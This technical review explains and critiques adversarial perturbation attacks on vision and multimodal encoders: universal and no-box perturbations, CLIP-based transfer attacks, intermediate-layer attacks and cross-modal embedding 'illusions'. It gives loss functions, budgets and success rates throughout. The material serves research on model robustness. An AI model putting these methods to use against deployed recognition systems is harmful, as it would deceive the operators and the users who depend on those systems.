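Maximising the product of the layers' mean activations, rather than their sum, keeps the optimiser from concentrating on one layer. If two layers have mean activations of 1 and 10, raising the second to 12 adds more to the sum than raising the first to 2, but it multiplies the product by only 1.2, while raising the first to 2 doubles it. Most of the pattern's pixels soon reach the limit on their size, where further steps have no effect, so the program halves the pattern's values every 300 steps.

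Mopuri and Garg report a fooling rate, here the share of images whose predicted label changes. On the network used to build the pattern, the rate ranged from 43.6% for VGG-19 to 81.6% for VGG-F, a much shallower network. On other networks trained on ImageNet, the rate averaged 41.3%. Optimising the pattern took one or two minutes, compared with one to four hours for the method that uses images.

In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) then measured how much some knowledge of the data would help. They replaced the mean activation with the Euclidean norm of each layer's activations and ran three versions: one with the pattern alone, one with the pattern added to random noise that has the mean and range of real photographs, and one with the pattern added to real training images. The final column gives the results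 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method, which uses images to change labels directly.

| Network | Pattern alone | With noise | With real images | Label-changing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 86.0% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| CaffeNet | 84.9% | 87.0% | 91.5% | 93.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6% | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| VGG-16 | 45.5% | 63.1% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| VGG-19 | 40.7% | 64.7% | 75.5% | 80.8% |
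| ResNet-152 | 29.8% | 37.3% | 66.7% | 84.0% |

Random patterns of the same size changed only 8% to 13% of labels, so even the weakest of these results is well above chance. Using images adds little on the two shallow networks but more than doubles the rate of changed labels on ResNet-152, where using them to change labels directly adds another 17 percentage points.

The noise helps because it imitates the strong signal of a picture, though it depicts nothing. Without it, the network receives inputs between −10 and 10 during the optimisation. In the attack, the pattern is added to a picture whose values run up to 255, and this much stronger signal largely determines which filters respond.

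Both "data-free" methods still use 1,000 held-out pictures to decide when to stop. Mopuri and colleagues took theirs from an unrelated dataset, but their noise uses the average of the training data. The highest rates also require the weights of the network under attack.

An attacker who uses images unlike the model's training data can do worse than one who uses no images. Mopuri and Garg found that, against a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the label-changing method achieved 28.2% when it used photographs of places, compared with 56.4% for their data-free pattern.

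They also argue that data-free patterns are less affected by a change in the victim's training data. When the victim was a VGG-16 trained on images of places instead of ImageNet, the fooling rate changed by 4 points for their pattern and fell by 19 points for the label-changing one. But the label-changing pattern started from a much higher rate. If that rate was the 77.8% in the table, the pattern would still fool the new victim on about 59% of images, compared with at most 51% for the data-free pattern.

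### Surrogates trained on twenty images

In Li and Guo's no-box setting, the attacker has no pretrained network and at most 20 labelled pictures from two classes, including the picture to alter. An ordinary classifier trained on so few pictures memorises them, and attacks built on it hardly transfer. Li and Guo therefore trained auto-encoders, in which an encoder compresses a picture into an embedding and a decoder turns the embedding back into a picture. Producing a whole picture gives the network far more to learn from than a single label does.

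An auto-encoder that only copies its input has no reason to distinguish the classes, so they tried harder tasks. In one, the network restores a rotated picture, and in another it reassembles a picture cut into four shuffled tiles. The most successful task uses the labels. The researchers pick one picture from each class as its prototype and train the network $g$ to turn every member of the class into that prototype:

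$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert g(x_i) - p_{y_i}\rVert^2,$$

where $p_{y_i}$ is the prototype for the class of picture $x_i$. To output the right prototype, the network must recognise the class. A version with 20 decoders learns 20 pairs of prototypes at once.

To attack an image, the program converts the distances between the network's output and the prototypes into class probabilities, then changes the image to raise the loss for the true class. After 200 steps, it takes another 100 to push the encoder's embedding further in the direction found so far. These last 100 steps are an embedding attack on a surrogate model.

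Li and Guo altered 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 0.1, about 25 colour levels, and tested them on eight classifiers.

| Surrogate | Training images | Victims' mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.3% |
| Copying auto-encoder | 20 | 57.8% |
| Shuffled tiles | 20 | 46.0% |
| Rotation | 20 | 45.4% |
| Prototypes, one decoder | 20 | 33.9% |
| Prototypes, 20 decoders | 20 | 31.3% |
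| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 36.3% |

The best small surrogate, trained on 20 images, beat the ResNet-50 on seven of the eight victims, even though the ResNet-50 was trained on the victims' entire training set of 1.2 million images. This result doesn't show that 20 images work as well as the full set, because the ResNet-50 attack apparently used only plain gradient steps and skipped the final stage, which pushes the embedding further to improve transfer. A fair comparison would use that stage in both attacks.

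The results on faces suggest that a large training set still helps when the attacker must make smaller changes. With ten pictures per surrogate, Li and Guo reduced the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition system from 100% to 15.4% at a budget of 0.1. An attack built on ArcFace, which was trained on millions of pictures, reduced it to 14.3%. At a budget of 0.08, the two attacks reduced accuracy to 33.7% and 21.9%, respectively.

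The method is also slow because it trains a separate surrogate for each altered picture, for up to 15,000 steps. Pretrained encoders have since become easy to obtain, and later no-box attacks start from CLIP.

### Adapting CLIP with labelled images

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023) found in *MF-CLIP* that perturbations built on CLIP's image encoder transferred less well than those built on an ImageNet classifier of the same ResNet-50 type. This is surprising because CLIP's training covered almost every subject, which seems ideal in a surrogate for an attacker without data.

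Their explanation concerns the margin, the gap between an image's similarity to its own class and its similarity to a rival class. In a plot of CLIP's embeddings of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, cats and dogs form separate clusters, but the breeds within each cluster lie close together. An attacker using CLIP can therefore tell only roughly where a breed classifier's boundaries are.

MF-CLIP widens these gaps before attacking. It adds a linear head to the image encoder and trains both on labelled pictures of the victim's classes, using a loss borrowed from face recognition. The loss adds 0.15 radians (about 8.6°) to the angle between each embedding and the weight vector of its own class. An embedding 60° from that vector is treated as 68.6° away, so its cosine drops from 0.50 to 0.36, and training keeps pulling the embedding towards the vector even after the image is classified correctly.

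MF-CLIP then trains a second network to alter images, within a budget of 16/255, so that the adapted model misclassifies them. The attack's loss uses the output of the new head on this adapted model, which serves as the surrogate, so MF-CLIP is a transferred label attack whose surrogate has a reshaped embedding.

Zhang and colleagues define success as the victim model's accuracy on clean images minus its accuracy on altered ones. Averaged over seven datasets, MF-CLIP scored 53.6, 59.4 and 54.5 points on three victim models, while the best competing method scored 41.7, 41.8 and 38.3. MF-CLIP's average lead is 15.2 points. Results vary widely by dataset, from above 90 points on satellite pictures to below 30 on stills from videos of human actions.

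The attack needs more data than the term "no-box" implies. The adaptation uses no pictures from the victim's training set, but it does use labelled pictures of the victim's classes. By default, these are the same test pictures that the attack then alters, so the surrogate has already learned their correct labels, an advantage that the rival attacks in the main comparison lacked.

In a further experiment, four of the rival attacks used a fine-tuned CLIP as their surrogate and improved only modestly. On flowers, with ResNet-18 as the victim, the best of them reached 8.4 points and MF-CLIP reached 56.1. The researchers attribute MF-CLIP's advantage to the wider margins. But MF-CLIP, unlike these four attacks, also uses a trained network to produce its perturbations, so either difference could explain the gain.

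MF-CLIP was also tested on ImageNet itself, where the rivals' ResNet-50 surrogate had presumably been trained on the victims' whole training set. MF-CLIP reduced the accuracy of three convolutional victims by 57 to 60 points, while the best rival reduced it by 26 to 28. On a vision transformer, the reductions were 24.9 and 9.8 points. If the adaptation again used the test pictures, the attacker had up to 50,000 labelled examples, so data was not scarce.

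### One perturbation from class names

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes UnivIntruder, which uses CLIP without retraining it and needs no pictures from the victim's dataset. It builds one universal perturbation that makes other models assign a chosen label, such as "hen", to any picture it is added to. The attacker must know the names of all the victim's classes and have a public collection of labelled pictures, which can show things outside those classes.

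Suppose a public picture $x$ shows a lamp, with the label $y$. UnivIntruder adds the perturbation, applies random changes to the result and measures how far CLIP's image embedding has moved:

$$D_x = f(\tilde{x}) - f(x),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered picture after the random changes. It also computes the movement in CLIP's text embeddings $g$ from "lamp" to "hen", $D_t = g(t) - g(y)$, and from "lamp" to each of the victim's other class names, $D_k$. The loss is a cross-entropy on the cosines between these movements:

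$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(D_x, D_t)}}{e^{\cos(D_x, D_t)} + \sum_k e^{\cos(D_x, D_k)}}.$$

Lowering it turns the image's movement toward "hen" and away from the other names. Using differences removes what the public pictures all share. If they all have a blue tint, for example, the tint affects both terms of $D_x$ and mostly cancels out, so little of the perturbation budget goes to correcting it.

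Xu and colleagues tested the perturbations on 85 models at a budget of 32/255. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images that receive the target label.

| Victim's dataset | Public pictures | Target | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ship | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | bicycle | 94.5% |
| Caltech-101 | ImageNet | barrel | 85.8% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-21K without ImageNet's classes | hen | 67.1% |

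Without the perturbation, fewer than 1% of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures received the target label. On ImageNet, "hen" was among the victim model's top five labels for 95.4% of the altered pictures. The researchers mention removing the victim's classes only from ImageNet-21K, so the other public datasets may include some of them.

The budget of 32/255 is four times the usual 8/255, and perturbations of this size were largely visible to ten volunteers in a survey. At 16/255, the mean attack success rate fell to 71.1% on CIFAR-10 and 30.4% on ImageNet. The rate also varied by target class: averaged over seven families of ImageNet models at 32/255, it was 69.7% for "hen" but only 23.0% for "labrador retriever", perhaps because ImageNet has many other dog breeds that the victim model can predict instead.

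Two recent targeted attacks that used a ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet training set, CGNC and FFT, did about as well as UnivIntruder, averaging 66.9% and 65.3% on the same seven model families at 32/255. They beat UnivIntruder on several convolutional families. On DenseNet, for example, FFT reached 94.5% and UnivIntruder 80.1%. On standard vision transformers, UnivIntruder reached 63.4% and neither of the other two exceeded 28%. Part of this difference may come from architecture rather than data, because UnivIntruder's surrogate was a vision transformer. UnivIntruder also has the harder task, because it uses one pattern for all pictures, while the other two attacks fit a new perturbation to each.

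When the same two attacks used plain CLIP as the surrogate, their averages fell to 28.2% and 11.2%, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding. UnivIntruder overcomes the problem without labelled pictures of the victim's classes. It compares the target with all the other class names, which does part of what MF-CLIP's adaptation does. Without the other names, its success rate on ImageNet ResNets fell from 77.6% to 20.4%. But it fell to 2.4% without the random changes, which slightly rotate, shift and resize each picture and blank out parts of it. Plain CLIP therefore transfers poorly not only because of narrow margins, but also because an attack can fit details of CLIP that other networks don't share.

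UnivIntruder can also reduce the number of queries a black-box attack needs. Against a ResNet-50, a query-based attack that started from UnivIntruder's perturbation needed 2,350 queries on average instead of 10,522, and it succeeded within 12 queries on half the pictures.

### When more examples stop helping

How much extra examples help depends on what the attacker has to learn from them. If the encoder is known and frozen, the attacker only needs to find a useful direction in its embedding space, and a few examples are enough, as SIAA's results with 200 training images showed. Attacks that train the surrogate's own weights keep improving for longer as examples are added. When MF-CLIP's training set of flower pictures grew tenfold from 199, which is fewer than two per class, its score rose from 27.4 to 56.1 points on ResNet-18 and from 29.8 to 61.4 on RegNetX. Even with the smaller set,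 MF-CLIP beat every rival attack in the main comparison.

Li and Guo's surrogates also improved with more images, though they worked reasonably well with ten or even two. Going from one decoder to five reduced the victim models' accuracy by 1.9 points, while going from ten to 20 reduced it by only 0.2. For the label-changing universal perturbations, Mopuri and Garg found that the fooling rate was still rising at 10,000 images.

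Using more images can make an attack weaker. Mopuri and colleagues built universal perturbations for a segmentation model and measured how much they changed its output, on a scale from 0 to 100. The perturbation built without data scored 55.9. The one built with all 10,582 training images scored 44.8, because about 65% of the pixels were background and the optimisation mostly targeted those. The one built with 2,833 images chosen to contain less background scored 66.7.

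Xu and colleagues compared words with examples by replacing UnivIntruder's class names with the embeddings of 1 to 16 pictures per class. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the names worked at least as well as 16 pictures. On a set of 83 celebrities' faces, a single picture of each person worked better than the names, and four were enough for an ASR above 90%. CLIP apparently associates a word like "hen" with the animal's appearance, but associates a person's name only weakly with their face. These pictures came from the victim model's own training data, however, and the attack still used a public collection of more than 200,000 faces.

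## Which layer to attack, and transfer to unknown networks

Perturbations built on a surrogate often fail against an unknown encoder; Sabour and colleagues measured a transfer rate of 54%. Several groups report better transfer when they attack a middle layer of the surrogate instead of its output.

### Why a middle layer might transfer better

An image network produces an embedding at every layer. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into parts and whole objects. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, suppose that different networks learn similar simple features but represent objects differently beyond some depth. If so, the best layer to attack is the last one before the networks diverge.

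Simple patterns, which networks detect in their earliest layers, are the most widely shared, but Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, offer a reason not to attack that early. To make a picture of a goose pass for a hippo, the attacker needs a layer where the surrogate already distinguishes the two animals. Later layers adapt this information to one network's output. The best layer would be one that separates the classes before this adaptation begins.

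Another argument is that a perturbation that has used its full pixel budget can still have a larger effect on a middle layer without becoming more visible, as Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) reports that a larger disturbance in the middle layers generally goes with better transfer. The direction of the disturbance also matters, and published attacks choose it in different ways.

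### Imitating an image or a class

The Activation Attack, by Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, moves the source image's embedding at layer $l$ toward that of an image $x_t$ from the target class:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \lVert f_l(x+\delta)-f_l(x_t)\rVert_2 .$$

This is essentially the guide-image loss, but the attacker chooses the layer based on how well the attack transfers to other networks. The attack also uses momentum, which adds each gradient to a running total of earlier ones so the steps follow persistent directions. The surrogates were the convolutional networks DenseNet-121 and VGG19. The attack beat competition-winning methods by more than 30% on measures of targeted success.

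Its weakness, according to the 2020 paper, is that it depends on one carefully chosen image and rarely succeeds on ImageNet. The successor, the feature-distribution attack, replaces the image with a learned description of the class. For each layer and class, Inkawhich and colleagues train a small network to estimate $p_l(c \mid x)$, the probability that the activations at layer $l$ come from an image of class $c$. The most successful version for reaching a chosen class $t$ maximises

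$$p_l(t \mid x+\delta) + \eta\,\frac{\lVert f_l(x+\delta)-f_l(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert_2},$$

so it moves toward the target class and away from the starting point. Another version lowers the probability of the original class instead of rewarding distance.

The researchers tested these attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps, counting only images that both networks had classified correctly before the attack. The averages below cover four pairs of networks, each with DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a different network as the victim. The target was a random class from the 1,000 in ImageNet.

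| Attack | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the output | 22% | 0.4% |
| Momentum attack on the output | 46% | 2.0% |
| Middle layer, toward the target class | 60% | 13.3% |
| Middle layer, also away from the original class | 89% | 17.8% |
| Middle layer, also away from the starting point | 81% | 25.0% |

The distance term nearly doubles targeted success even though its weight η is only one millionth, probably because the attack uses only the sign of its accumulated gradient. Once the small network assigns the target class a probability near one, its gradient nearly vanishes, and even the tiny distance term can determine which way each pixel moves.

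In a preliminary test with ten classes, all three versions also beat the Activation Attack at producing the chosen label. However, they need far more data, because their small networks learn from the whole ImageNet training set, which is also the victims' training set. Success also depended on the surrogate. The best version produced the chosen label on 34% of images with DenseNet-121, 18% with ResNet-50, and only 2.3% with VGG19.

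### Enlarging an existing perturbation

The Intermediate Level Attack starts from an image $x'$ that an ordinary attack has already altered. That attack changed the embedding at layer $l$ by $\Delta' = f_l(x') - f_l(x)$, which serves as a guide direction. The attacker then looks for a new image $x''$, within the same budget, whose change $\Delta'' = f_l(x'') - f_l(x)$ has the largest dot product with the guide:

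$$\max_{x''}\; \Delta'' \cdot \Delta' .$$

Suppose the guide is (1, 0). A change of (2, 0) follows it exactly and scores 2, while a change of (3, 3) points 45° away but scores 3, so the attack prefers the second. A more flexible loss separates size from direction:

$$\alpha\,\frac{\lVert\Delta''\rVert}{\lVert\Delta'\rVert} + \cos(\Delta'',\Delta').$$

With α = 0.1, the exact match scores 1.20 and the larger change scores 1.13. With α = 3, the value used in the experiment below, the larger change scores far higher than the exact match. Huang and colleagues found that the flexible loss can outperform the dot product, but only after substantial tuning of α for each network.

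Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, argue that when an attack fixes a direction first and enlarges the disturbance afterwards, the disturbance inevitably drifts away from the guide, and that this can weaken the result. Their alternative optimises direction and size in a single stage.

The 2018 version of the attack gives the clearest figures on depth. Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 surrogate to attack three other convolutional networks, with all four trained on CIFAR-10 and a budget of just under 4 colour levels. They ran ten steps of an ordinary label attack, then ten steps of enlargement. The last row shows 20 steps of the label attack alone. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

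| Layer attacked | Surrogate's accuracy | Victims' mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 12.3% | 38.7% |
| Normalisation after it | 12.6% | 40.3% |
| Block 1 | 15.4% | 45.8% |
| Block 2 | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| Block 3 | 7.4% | 30.3% |
| Block 4 | 5.5% | 47.5% |
| Class scores | 6.0% | 48.8% |
| Label attack only | 3.3% | 49.6% |

The label attack is the strongest against the surrogate but transfers worst to the victims. As the hypothesis predicts, attacking block 3 gives the best transfer, and nearly all the benefit disappears one block later. The early layers fit the hypothesis less well, since transfer does not improve steadily with depth, and attacking the first convolution transfers better than attacking block 1.

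### Suppressing the strongest activations

The Feature Disruptive Attack avoids the choice of layer by attacking many at once. (It shares the abbreviation FDA with the feature-distribution attack.) Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, reason that the strongest activations usually support the network's current prediction. At each position in the image, they divide the activations into those above the average, $S_i$, and those below it, $\bar{S}_i$. The attack weakens the first group and strengthens the second, summed over the layers $i$:

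$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \sum_i \Big(\log\lVert f_i(x+\delta)_{\bar{S}_i}\rVert_2 - \log\lVert f_i(x+\delta)_{S_i}\rVert_2\Big).$$

If the activations at one position are (6, 1, 0, 1), the average is 2 and only the 6 lies above it. The position contributes log(1.41/6), or about −1.45. If the attack changes the activations to (2, 3, 2, 2), the contribution rises to log(4.12/2), or 0.72. The strong response that described the picture has dropped from 6 to 2, and the network now responds to features that are not in the picture.

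In white-box tests on five ImageNet networks, with a budget of 4 colour levels and five steps, the Feature Disruptive Attack changed the label of 97.7% to 99.8% of images. PGD changed 92.6% to 99.9%, doing slightly better on two networks and worse on three. The attacks differed more in which labels the images received. On ResNet-152, the new label after PGD had ranked 21st on average before the attack, so the network often switched to a similar class. With the Feature Disruptive Attack, the average rank was 413th.

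Ganeshan and colleagues also reconstructed images from the attacked embeddings. After PGD, the reconstructions still resembled the original image, even though the network had mislabelled it. This matters when the victim uses the same encoder for another task. They built perturbations on a public Inception-v3 network and applied them to Show-and-Tell, a captioning system that had fine-tuned this network for two million steps. At a budget of 8/255, captions scored 103.2 on CIDEr without an attack, 48.0 after PGD and 4.9 after the Feature Disruptive Attack. Captions generated from pure noise scored 2.8.

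That is strong evidence for disrupting features when the victim has a different output head, and it shows that attacks made on a public encoder can still work after the encoder is fine-tuned. It is little evidence of transfer to unknown encoders, because the captioning system started from the surrogate's weights.

### Finding the best layer

Research on the Intermediate Level Attack and the feature-distribution attack suggests that the best layer to attack is at a similar depth in several networks. In DenseNet-121, which has four blocks, both groups found it at or just after the end of the third block, although one used CIFAR-10 and the other ImageNet. The best layer was the third of four blocks in ResNet-18 and near the end of the third block in ResNet-50.

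GoogLeNet was an exception in the 2018 experiments, where its best layer to attack came after only two of its nine main modules. Attacking a layer after the eighth module worked nearly as well, leaving the victims' accuracy at most 1.2 percentage points higher. This pattern is hard to explain with a single turning point where features change from general to specific to one network.

Huang and colleagues propose a way to choose the layer without testing any victim. The attacker runs the attack once for each layer of the surrogate and plots how much each run enlarges the original disturbance at every depth. The enlargement usually peaks at the targeted layer, and the rule is to choose the latest layer that still shows a peak. A peak means the attack can disturb the layer strongly, and a late layer has fewer layers after it to dampen the disturbance. The rule chose block 3 for ResNet-18. For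 GoogLeNet it chose the layer after the eighth module, which was only slightly less effective than the best layer.

The attacker can also target only part of a layer. Huang and colleagues attacked each of 256 channels in one ResNet-18 layer separately and tested the resulting images on GoogLeNet. Attacks on channels whose activations varied more across the dataset transferred better, perhaps because these channels carry more of the information that different networks share.

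Inkawhich and colleagues used their small class networks to look for signs of the best layer to attack. Up to that layer, the small networks' predictions agreed only loosely with the surrogate's output, and beyond it the agreement rose sharply. They also compared how many tiny steps an image needs to enter another class's region with how many it needs to enter its own. By this measure, the classes were best separated in DenseNet-121 and worst in VGG19, which matches how well these networks worked as surrogates. But they identified the best layers from transfer results before looking for these signs, and they had only three networks, so the signs still need to be tested on new networks.

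Depth also affects the kind of error an attack causes. Perturbations built at early layers often made the victim misclassify the image but rarely produced the chosen class. The disturbance grew as it passed through the network but did not become specific to a class. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer therefore has more freedom in choosing the layer. In a separate test of untargeted attacks at 4/255 and 8/255, simply maximising the distance from the original activations slightly outperformed every other method when DenseNet-121 was the surrogate.

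### Tuned layers and weak baselines

Inkawhich and colleagues chose the layers using the same victims that appear in the final test, which favours the new attack and may account for some of the reported gain. The bias is probably modest, since a layer that worked well for one victim also worked well for the other. The source-only rule avoids the problem and loses little accuracy.

The choice of baseline matters more. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues with ResNet-18, the enlargement at block 3 had these effects on the three victims' mean accuracy:

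| Starting attack | Without enlargement | With enlargement | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label attack | 49.6% | 30.3% | 19.3 |
| Label attack with momentum | 38.0% | 32.7% | 5.3 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 86.8% | 46.9% | 39.9 |

The attack that transferred worst to begin with gains the most. Momentum adds almost no computation, so any attacker would use it, and the fairest estimate of the benefit here is about 5 points. Victim models are even slightly more accurate against the enlarged momentum attack than against the enlarged ordinary one.

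On ImageNet, the gain was larger against a stronger baseline. Huang and colleagues built perturbations on Inception-v3 and tested them on two related networks. A label attack that randomly resizes the image at every step, a common aid to transfer, reduced the two networks' accuracy to 50.2% and 54.6%. Enlarging the disturbance at a middle layer lowered these to 26.7% and 29.3%. The researchers also reimplemented an earlier attack, TAP, which maximises the disturbance at all layers together. TAP alone reduced accuracy to 21.5% and 26.0%, and adding enlargement reduced it to 16.3% and 21.7%. Disturbing inner layers therefore seems to help even without choosing a particular one.

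The targeted results are also weak because every attack in the feature-distribution experiments ran for only ten steps, which may be too few for an output-based attack to reach a chosen class on another network. A success rate of 2% could therefore reflect slow progress as well as poor transfer. A fairer comparison would run all the attacks to convergence with the same budget, momentum and random resizing, and would choose the layer using only the surrogate. It would also include transformers, because these experiments used convolutional networks trained on labelled images.

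### Transfer between CLIP, DINOv2 and SWAG

The networks in those experiments had similar designs and, within each experiment, the same training data. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) tested encoders trained in quite different ways. CLIP learns from images and captions, DINOv2 from images alone, and SWAG from loosely labelled images. The paper's attack is essentially the backbone attack of Arakelyan and colleagues with momentum and random resizing added. Gu and colleagues explain that the resizing keeps the perturbation from overfitting to the surrogate.

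The victim models were the large versions of DINOv2 and SWAG, each frozen, with a linear head that classifies cat and dog breeds. With a budget of 16/255 and 20 steps, their accuracy fell to the following levels.

| Surrogate | DINOv2 victim | SWAG victim |
|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders | 38.1% | 11.0% |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 3.2% | 14.7% |
| Smaller SWAG | 70.3% | 10.6% |
| Two CLIP encoders and smaller DINOv2 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
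| Two CLIP encoders and smaller SWAG | 30.6% | 4.8% |

Replacing the linear head with a nearest-neighbour classifier changed accuracy by less than three points. The choice of surrogate matters more. A smaller model from the victim's own family is a very good surrogate for DINOv2. Transfer between families is uneven. Perturbations built on DINOv2 nearly disable SWAG, while those built on SWAG leave DINOv2 with most of its accuracy.

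DINOv2 is again harder to attack, as it was among the fake-image detectors. But attacks made with two CLIP encoders damage it far more here than in the detector test, probably because this test doubles the budget, uses two surrogates instead of one, adds random resizing, and has 37 classes instead of two.

Inkawhich and colleagues also attacked eight CLIP encoders used with text classes. Adding DINOv2 to a pair of CLIP surrogates reduced the other CLIP models' mean accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 4.0% on pet breeds, and from 15.3% to 10.4% on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. A perturbation that has to move the embeddings of dissimilar encoders probably depends less on the quirks of any one encoder. Random noise of the same size had little effect, so the damage comes from the direction of the perturbation.

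The best single CLIP surrogate was the largest transformer, and the researchers suggest that size may explain this. Size cannot be the only cause, because two transformers of the same type gave very different results. Attacks made with the OpenAI-trained one left the other models with 57.6% accuracy on pet breeds, compared with 19.4% for the LAION-trained one. Five of the eight encoders came from LAION, so its models may have done better partly because more of their target models were closely related to them.

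Some systems also have a detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs. With the two CLIP encoders and DINOv2 as surrogates, the attack pushed the scores of 95.5% of pet pictures below the threshold at which the DINOv2 victim accepts 95% of unaltered ones. The attacked embeddings look like those of pictures from outside the task, whereas imitating a guide has the opposite effect.

### Gradient components peculiar to the surrogate

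Transfer also depends on whether the surrogate and the victim have similar gradients. For a small perturbation δ, the victim's loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{victim}} \approx g_{\text{victim}} \cdot \delta ,$$

where $g_{\text{victim}}$ is the gradient of the victim's loss. A perturbation that follows the surrogate's gradient will raise the victim's loss only as far as the two gradients agree. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, argue that part of the surrogate's gradient reflects the model rather than the picture, and that this part causes attacks to fail on other models.

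They optimised perturbations on a CLIP transformer using a real image, random noise, or the average of all images in the dataset. They then added each perturbation to the real image and tested it on other models. The perturbations built on noise or the average image transferred worse to ALBEF and TCL, two models that combine images and text differently from CLIP, but transferred better to a convolutional version of CLIP. The gradients followed the same pattern, with those from real images agreeing more closely with the gradients of ALBEF and TCL. The noise perturbations may therefore depend on features shared across the CLIP family rather than features specific to one surrogate.

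Their method, DeBias-Attack, estimates this component and removes most of it. It computes a main gradient $g$ from a perturbation optimised on the real image, and a reference gradient $r$ from one optimised on the average image with a little noise. The corrected direction is

$$d = g - 0.9\,\frac{\max(g\cdot r,\,0)}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\; r .$$

If $g$ = (3, 0.5) and $r$ = (2, 1), the fraction is 6.5/5 = 1.3 and $d$ is (0.66, −0.67). The program adds $d$ to the current image's own gradient and uses the signs of the sum for the next step. If the image's gradient is also (3, 0.5), the sum is (3.66, −0.17), so the second pixel moves in the opposite direction from the one its gradient alone would give.

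The attack also replaces one word in the caption. Yu and colleagues tested it on image and caption retrieval with a budget of 8/255 and eight steps, and counted it as successful when the correct caption was no longer the top result. They compared it with rival methods, including GLEAM, which is generally the strongest of them.

| Surrogate → victim | PGD | GLEAM | DeBias-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
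| CLIP transformer → ALBEF | 3.3% | 51.8% | 61.5% |
| CLIP transformer → TCL | 4.8% | 50.3% | 65.0% |
| CLIP transformer → convolutional CLIP | 13.5% | 79.3% | 83.0% |
| ALBEF → CLIP transformer | 11.0% | 66.9% | 70.1% |
| ALBEF → TCL | 24.5% | 96.3% | 97.7% |
| TCL → ALBEF | 35.1% | 98.2% | 93.4% |

The advantage is largest when attacks transfer from CLIP to the two models of a different design, as the theory predicts. From TCL to the closely related ALBEF, the correction does worse than GLEAM, possibly because it removes a component that both models share and that would have helped. However, the attack does slightly better than GLEAM from ALBEF to TCL, so the similarity between the models does not fully explain the loss.

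The perturbations also reduced performance on tasks for which Yu and colleagues had not optimised them. Accuracy at locating a described object fell from 58.5% to 44.3%, and the CIDEr score for captions fell from 133.3 to 56.3. The average advantage over GLEAM on the object-locating task was only 1.9 points, so the correction helps much less there than it does in retrieval when perturbations are transferred from CLIP to ALBEF or TCL.

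## Steering one modality's embedding toward another's

In a shared embedding space like CLIP's, an attacker can steer an image toward a text by changing the pixels until the image's embedding is close to the text's. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) calls the result an illusion. A person sees the original picture, while a model responds as if it had received the text. SIAA also steers images toward sentences, but it first trains a projection for its two classes, whereas an illusion needs no training and can target any text.

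### How the error spreads

Let $f$ be the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder and $t$ the chosen text. The attacker uses PGD to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = 1 - \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(t)\big).$$

The same loss works for a sound if $f$ is an audio encoder. Most of the experiments used ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two public models that extend CLIP to other modalities, or kinds of input. Both add sound, and ImageBind also accepts other inputs, such as thermal images.

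Systems built on such a space use only the embedding, whatever input it came from. A classifier compares it with class names, a search engine compares it with captions, an image generator draws a picture from it, and a language model describes it. If an altered recording of a barking dog has an embedding close to that of a text about a concert, all of these systems are likely to treat it as a concert. Zhang, Jha and colleagues demonstrated this with one recording. As its similarity to the text rose, the systems' interpretation changed until they treated the barking as a classical concert.

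The attack works even if the victim application doesn't accept text. For example, an application that describes photographs aloud takes only images, but an attacker can still steer a photograph's embedding toward that of a sentence. The attack can also work when the encoder wasn't trained on pairs of the two modalities. ImageBind's training included no sounds paired with text, but the attack still works between them because ImageBind relates both to images.

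### The modality gap

Image embeddings occupy one region of these spaces and text embeddings another, so even an image and its matching text are not close together. The separation between the regions is the modality gap. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure it in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* as the distance between the average text embedding and the average image embedding.

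The table shows the average cosine similarities that Zhang, Jha and colleagues measured for matched pairs, random pairs, and the same random pairs after the attack. The budget was 16/255 for images and 0.05 for sounds, which ImageBind represents as spectrograms.

| Encoder and modalities | Matched pair | Random pair | Random pair after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind, image and text | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
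| AudioCLIP, image and text | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| ImageBind, sound and label | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| ImageBind, sound and caption | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| ImageBind, heat image and text | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

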